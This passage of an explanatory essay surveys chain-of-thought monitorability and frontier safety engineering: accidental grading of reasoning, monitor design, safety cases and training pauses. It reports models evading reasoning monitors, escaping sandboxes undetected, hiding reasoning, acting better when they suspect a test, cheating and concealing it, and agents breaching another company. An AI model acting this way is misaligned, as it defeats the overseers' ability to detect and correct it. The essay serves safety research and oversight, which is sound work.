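A developer can enforce the constraint by removing the chain of thought from each transcript before passing the rest to a grader. But a frontier model trains on many kinds of task, often with separate grading code, and a mistake in the code for any of them can let the reasoning through. The developer therefore also needs a monitor that detects when a grader receives the reasoning.

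OpenAI built an automated system that detects when graders have access to a model's chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a test that anyone with access to the training code could run. The tester takes a recorded training episode, changes only the chain of thought, and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the chain of thought has influenced it.

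A test like this checks the design constraint directly. Most of the conditions in the earlier cases can't be checked this way because they involve quantities that nobody can observe, such as the angle between a proxy and the true reward.

### Accidental grading at two companies

Both companies have broken the constraint by accident. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The other, with Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had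 not made clear whether it wanted to avoid such training.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI then ran its new detection system on past training runs and found the same kind of mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

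Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what Anthropic's graders received would probably have caught the 8% error. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one exposed episode.

| Share of episodes exposed | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | Over 99.9% |
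| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | 10% |

Manual inspection is good enough for large errors, but finding the smallest one with 95% probability would take about 30,000 samples, so automated tests are the only practical way to find it. Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a process that caught faulty training tasks fairly reliably before Anthropic used them. It also suspects that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for checking all the tasks, which different groups had written in parallel.

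Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring in its argument that Mythos Preview was safe, so the error did not undermine much of that argument. A similar error matters more for OpenAI, which treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases.

The discoveries also came too late for the simplest fallback, returning to an earlier checkpoint, which Korbak and colleagues suggest if monitorability falls during training. These models had already finished training, and OpenAI had released its own.

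### What OpenAI tested afterwards

OpenAI looked for damage by checking whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores, and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, which stayed fairly constant.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, defines this score as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and correctly clears 80% of good behaviour scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears good behaviour. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

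OpenAI concluded that there were "no clear reductions" in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer, who saw an early draft, wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

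Small or rare effects remain a concern. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so comparing grades could easily miss an effect on 1% of them. Such an effect could still matter because training runs are so large. The reviewer supposes that a run might use ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its grades, the error would have affected 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

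The monitorability score could also miss a change in something models rarely write. Suppose a model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of the episodes the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked the model down each time. This would affect only 15 in a million episodes overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). The model might stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

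The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, which they would want before training a successor.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders score the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But OpenAI did not test rare admissions, which might change at a different rate.

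Some of OpenAI's conclusions rest on evidence it has not published. The reviewer considers the analysis reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but says it would not convince someone who suspected the company of selective reporting.

### When graders see only the answer

Even if developers comply fully with the constraint, training can still change the reasoning in other ways. The same network writes the chain of thought and the answer, so training on answers alone can alter both. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on flaws in the older models' reasoning. Redwood Research thinks both effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on the grading.

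Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the reward is wrong. They trained three open models on three tasks: answering within a word limit, comparing two responses that people had rated equally good, and solving programming problems. The control models got a correct reward, while the others were rewarded for exceeding the word limit, favouring responses from Gemini over Claude, or passing some but not all of a program's tests. The reward depended only on the final output.

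On average, the models with the wrong reward showed the behavior it rewarded in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long.

Unlike most faulty rewards in real training, these rewards directly contradicted the instructions, so 18% may be unusually low. The experiment still shows that hiding the reasoning from graders is not enough to keep it informative.

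Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model study training examples with high and low rewards and describe what it guessed was being rewarded. When they put this description in the prompt during training, the models began to mention the real aim in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The graders still saw only the output, so this remedy is compatible with the design constraint.

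### Harder problems without written reasoning

The argument for monitoring is strongest on tasks that a model cannot do without writing down its reasoning. The range of such tasks is shrinking, for reasons unrelated to graders.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains (controllability). A rise in either makes the chain of thought less dependable as evidence.

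| Development choice | Effect in the OpenAI study | Does the grading constraint prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without written steps | No |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without written steps | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | Only where it comes from grading the reasoning |
| Training on text from other models | Can increase controllability | No |

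Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a developer could hardly forbid lowering it without giving up progress in general. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and asked all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

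A model's architecture determines how many steps it can take before it has to write. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so a network that went through its 100 layers four times could do about 400 steps in a row instead of 100. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a looped transformer.

The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability and rules out both architectural changes and direct pressure on the reasoning as causes. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. If OpenAI is right, Astra became harder to monitor even though its developers obeyed the constraint.

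Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but together the measures indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale up.

### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute had predicted something similar in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and assessed how the ability to oversee AI systems was likely to change. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which used the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

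In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems at about the 40-minute level, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model reached about the 6-minute level.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an independent estimate based on a wider range of tasks. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts without written reasoning. For Astra this is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tests. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

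The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Newer models were better at this than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models leave content out in normal use, without such instructions.

A developer who can no longer rely on a model's reasoning could monitor its actions alone. The institute tested this too, by asking models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the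 most complicated actions.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI describes this trend but still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### The drop at OpenAI

Developers' own test results are consistent with the institute's. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but by September its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

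Forkast, a trade news site, reported that controllability had risen from 16.1% to 60.9% for reasoning of the same length. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

These results come from a model instructed to evade. In ordinary use, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, since a model has less freedom over text it needs for its own calculations. But as models get better at unwritten reasoning, more tasks need little written reasoning.

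According to The Stack, Korbak, who later worked at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but says it also needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If protecting the chain of thought from training is not enough, developers could try to train it to be more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a separate training stage with a reward that estimates how much the reasoning helps to predict the model's output, beyond what the prompt reveals.

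For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the pair (zᵢ, oᵢ) is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives output o after prompt x and reasoning z.

Suppose the model writes four chains of thought. One output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had been equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict it.

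Two additions make the method safer. The reward stops increasing for the most informative quarter of the chains, so training concentrates on the others. Training also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative. For one small model that cheated on programming tasks and concealed it, training cut cheating from 86.3% of answers to 26.6% and raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of answers to 17%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When training simply rewarded longer reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

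Another model, acting as a customer-service agent, had learned to deny product defects. Its denials fell from 55.6% of the relevant cases to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. The method also helped with undamaged models. On one set of harmful requests, it raised a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe answers from 63.8% to 74.6% (guessing would score 50%).

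### Does this keep the condition or break it?

Taken literally, the proposal breaks the constraint because it computes a reward from the chain of thought and uses that reward to change the text. Redwood Research's test would detect this, since altering the reasoning alters the reward.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reply that the method needs no monitor and so avoids training against one. This is a reasonable defence of the method's purpose, because a grader that punishes suspicious reasoning gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks more innocent. Under this method, innocent-looking reasoning followed by a harmful output would usually earn less reward than reasoning that made the harmful output predictable.

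*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers some support for this distinction. Its framework describes how a reward for the reasoning interacts with the reward for the output. When reasoning that scores well also leads to a correct output, training reinforces useful and transparent text. The framework predicted monitorability in experiments on two tasks, one involving code and the other a record of coin flips.

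A rival proposal, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), breaks the constraint more plainly. It plants an influence in the prompt and uses a language model to check whether the reasoning discloses it. The reward is +4 if the model follows the influence and discloses it, −2 if it does only one of these, and 0 if it does neither. This rewards honesty about the influence, but it also rewards the model more for following the influence openly than for ignoring it. The grader also has to be told what to look for, whereas Anwar and colleagues want reasoning that reveals problems nobody has anticipated.

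Anwar and colleagues' method still relies on an assumption about readability, because the reward measures whether the reasoning is informative to the model itself, not whether it is clear to a person. The penalty discourages private meanings but cannot rule them out. They also accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning. In the setting where they report testing for it, they did not find a meaningful increase in controllability after accounting for text length.

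A developer who adopted the method would need a more precise constraint, such as one that allows this one formula in a dedicated training stage but still bans every other reward that depends on the reasoning. The detection software would need a matching exception, and someone would have to approve it. Korbak and colleagues left room for such choices when they warned that a firm commitment to protect reasoning in its current form could block better safety methods.

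The method strengthens a model's habit of writing informative reasoning, but it cannot make the model need that reasoning again. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything keeps that ability. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents that act over many steps would take a lot of compute, because the reward requires scoring each output against several alternative chains of thought.

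## Whether such constraints are practical for frontier training

A developer that wants to keep frontier training inside an operating envelope relies on five premises:

1. The theory describes the system that the developer actually trains.
2. The list of assumptions is complete.
3. The developer can measure each assumption well enough, even after training has adapted the model to the measurement.
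4. A safe fallback exists.
5. Someone will bear the cost.

The fallback has the best support, because developers have already paused frontier training when something went wrong. Measurement has the least support, because the newest models often suspect they are being tested and may then behave differently.

### Whether the theory fits the model

Many of the theorems in the three cases describe things much simpler than a frontier model, or require more precision than anyone can achieve. Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule in worlds with at most 512 states. Nayebi's bound on corrigibility requires scores that are nearly right in every possible history.

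Scale adds to the difficulty because results from one model may not carry over to a larger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives a similar reason why it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

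Developers can rely less on this premise by choosing constraints whose proofs assume little about the network. The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards applies to any policy that generates text, so clipping the rewards rules out that failure in a frontier model as well as a small one. LeanGuard's proof is about the program that checks an agent's actions, so the agent can be any model. These constraints guarantee less, however, because a clipped reward can still be wrong and LeanGuard enforces only the rules someone has written down.

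To make stronger promises, developers have to extrapolate from smaller models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to do this carefully. In August the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. The results can reveal problems early, but they are reassuring only if the larger run behaves like the smaller ones.

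### Safety cases as a record of assumptions

Other industries already use safety cases, documents in which engineers record assumptions and critics challenge them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

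A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose main claim is that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two smaller ones: that the model, even without safeguards, would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

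Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. For example, a critic might point out that testers gave the model too little time to find a vulnerability. The developer could repeat the test with more time or make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some critics come from outside the company and explicitly aim to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

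Two leading developers have moved in this direction. OpenAI wants companies to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight numbered claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", states the completeness premise explicitly, so critics can challenge it. The claim means roughly that Anthropic has considered the important ways harm could happen.

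Critics need access to test records as well as a written report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in the reasoning but not problems in test records they haven't seen. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

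### How sure a developer has to be

Once the assumptions are written down, a developer can work out how reliable each one has to be. Barrett and colleagues considered a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component. The seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% confidence, and multiplying the seven probabilities gives 95.2%.

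A full safety case has many more components. With 70, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about uncertain future events. They suggest using a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But the estimates could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

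The requirement is less severe if several arguments support the same claim and any one of them would be enough. Anthropic gives four reasons to believe that its models do not have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. They are its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. If each reason had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But a model that could hide misalignment from testers might undermine several of them at once.

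### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Confidence in the listed assumptions doesn't help if an important one is missing, and nobody can prove that a list is complete. OpenAI discovered a gap after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had not been monitoring the model involved. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

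OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest: frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. It did not monitor every other run that used tools. That decision depended on an assumption about the unmonitored models' abilities, and OpenAI had no monitor to check that assumption. The Ariane 5 engineers made a similar mistake when they left variables unprotected.

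Developers' published policies do little to expose such gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that doesn't define acceptable risk still sets a level through its choice of safeguards, but that level is an unstated assumption that outsiders can't easily examine.

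These scores cover written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. The policies have also changed since then, and OpenAI is rewriting its own. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could close much of the gap without new research.

Feakins and colleagues add that AI developers tend to start their safety cases too late. Developers write most safety cases for frontier AI to show that a finished model is safe to release. Aerospace engineers instead justify a system by the decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case begun only after the model is finished can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made.

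One of their examples is a new architecture that performs better but makes a model's chain of thought harder to interpret. They think managers should consider this risk before anyone builds the model. OpenAI's proposal would require documentation before release, but only when a reinforcement learning run is about to continue. By then the developer has chosen the architecture and finished most of the pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues found that architecture and pretraining can both improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, so the developer would make two decisions that could weaken monitoring before writing the safety case.

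The best protection against a missing assumption is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the list of assumptions. A sandbox with no internet connection limits what a model can damage, whether or not its developers predicted the failure. Developers can also add to the list after each incident, as engineers did in older industries. Stelling and colleagues warn against relying on incidents to reveal gaps, because some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

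### Why most alarms may be false

Even a complete list of assumptions is useful only if developers can tell when one fails. Suppose an assumption is violated in one of 1,000 checks, and a monitor detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Because violations are so rare, even this fairly accurate monitor raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

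A second monitor can help. Suppose it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently, and checks every alarm from the first. About 89% of the alarms that both raise are then real. But a system that requires both alarms catches only 81% of violations.

OpenAI described a system of this kind in August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. A 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million checks, too many for staff to review unless the investigators filter them first.

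Real violations can be much rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

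This suggests that such incidents were rare, but four known cases are too few to measure how many incidents the scan might miss. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access.

### Training around a monitor

A monitor's error rates can also change during training. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 of every 10,000 episodes, and the monitor catches nine of them. Training that penalises the model for each alarm may eliminate those nine violations and leave the tenth, so the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to zero. A developer who still assumed a 90% detection rate would see no alarms and wrongly conclude that the model had stopped breaking the rule.

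If the remaining kind of violation earns reward, further training will make the model commit it more often, and the monitor will not flag it.

Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one monitor out of the reward and recalibrating it as training continues. The rule against grading a model's chain of thought has the same purpose, although the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that this separation can fail unnoticed. A monitor can also lose its independence without entering the reward. If developers try many versions of a training recipe and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may select a model whose faults the monitor can't detect.

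### Models that recognise tests

Many assumptions concern how a model will behave in ordinary use, and developers usually check them with tests. A test result is informative only if the model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, so the figure alone is not proof that the test results were misleading.

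cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An AI investigator reads signals from inside the model and looks for transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. The investigator found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

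*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

The author calls these results tentative, and they come from one rather artificial task, but they illustrate the danger for a release check. If a developer capped the cheating rate at 10%, this model would pass when it knew about the test and fail badly when it didn't.

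Tests are still useful even if good behaviour in them proves little, because bad behaviour is evidence of misalignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during one of UK AISI's tests. In simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation.

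Tests can therefore expose a broken assumption more reliably than they can confirm a sound one, but a developer needs that confirmation to keep training. Confirmation is easier to get for conditions in the developer's own code, such as a limit on the reward, because the developer can check the logged values whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### Failures that come together

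Developers often combine several safeguards because each is imperfect. Dung and Mai examined how well this can work by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes. Combining techniques gives less protection the more often one condition defeats several of them.

Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all three, they fail together about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often, even though each safeguard still fails 10% of the time.

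Evaluation awareness could be a cause of this kind. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could distort a release check, an outside audit and the data used to calibrate a monitor. Weaknesses shared between models could be another. UK AISI notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, so an argument that misleads the agent could also mislead its monitor.

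Developers can reduce this risk by combining safeguards that have different weaknesses. Misleading reasoning might fool a language model that reads it, but it has no effect on a rule that blocks connections to the internet. Even these safeguards are not fully independent, because a model skilled at cyberattacks might both get through the block and tamper with the logs.

### Pausing a training run

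When a monitor does raise an alarm, developers can pause the run or restore a checkpoint, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

OpenAI has tried such constraints. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

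How quickly a fallback takes effect matters here. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot do so conclusively, the company expects them to pause the activity, which is a cautious default when the evidence is unclear.

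日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI could halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the August targets still applied, noticing a problem and deciding what to do could take about an hour, roughly a hundred times as long as stopping. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI avoids this delay in one important case by stopping work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

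A fallback can also fail when someone needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch at OpenAI did not work in September. Developers therefore need to test their stopping mechanisms regularly, as nuclear operators test their standby generators.

### What a pause cannot undo

Pausing training or restoring an old checkpoint cannot reverse what a model has already done outside the training run, such as copying a password or changing another company's files.

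Late discovery makes this problem worse. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Restoring a checkpoint from before January would not have helped the organisation whose system the model had entered. In the meantime, a faulty model may also have written text that developers used to train its successors.

Restoring a checkpoint does not remove the cause of a fault either. Suppose a training process produces a faulty model in 80% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the faulty models and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. If the developer restarts until a run passes, the model that passes is faulty about 29% of the time. The developer has to find out why the runs go wrong and change the process before trying again.

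The fallback is therefore safest while a model is sealed off from the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides its safeguards into three stages. OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes during research, tests and closely monitors it during internal use, and adds further protections after release. A pause can undo less at each successive stage because the model has had more contact with the world. After release, people may also depend on services the model runs, so switching it off suddenly could itself cause harm, as it could with an aircraft.

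### Who bears the cost

Constraints take computing power and time, and some make the model less capable. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power models use to produce output) of the work it covers. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, although Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. If such work took up half of a run's computing power, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The losses from other constraints could be larger. In Karwowski and colleagues' small experiments, stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average.

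A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its rivals. The policies that Stelling and colleagues examined leave companies plenty of room to avoid this. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and the policies often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could weaken together. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

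California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also discourage them from making precise ones, because a company that publishes an exact limit on training takes a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer policy avoids.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. However, the company paused after its agents had broken into another company, when the danger was obvious. An operating envelope would require a developer to stop when an assumption fails, even if the model still seems to be working well. There is much less evidence that companies will stop under those conditions while their competitors keep training.

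Common rules could make the choice easier by placing similar burdens on everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that the leading developers act together to pace development, with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring and coordination easier.

That document leaves the details of pacing to later proposals. One possible rule would place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine the kind of records METR did not see when it reviewed Anthropic's argument. Another could make every developer wait a set period before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers would then have time to check their assumptions without losing ground to rivals under the same law. A national law would not bind developers abroad, and OpenAI also calls for international collaboration.
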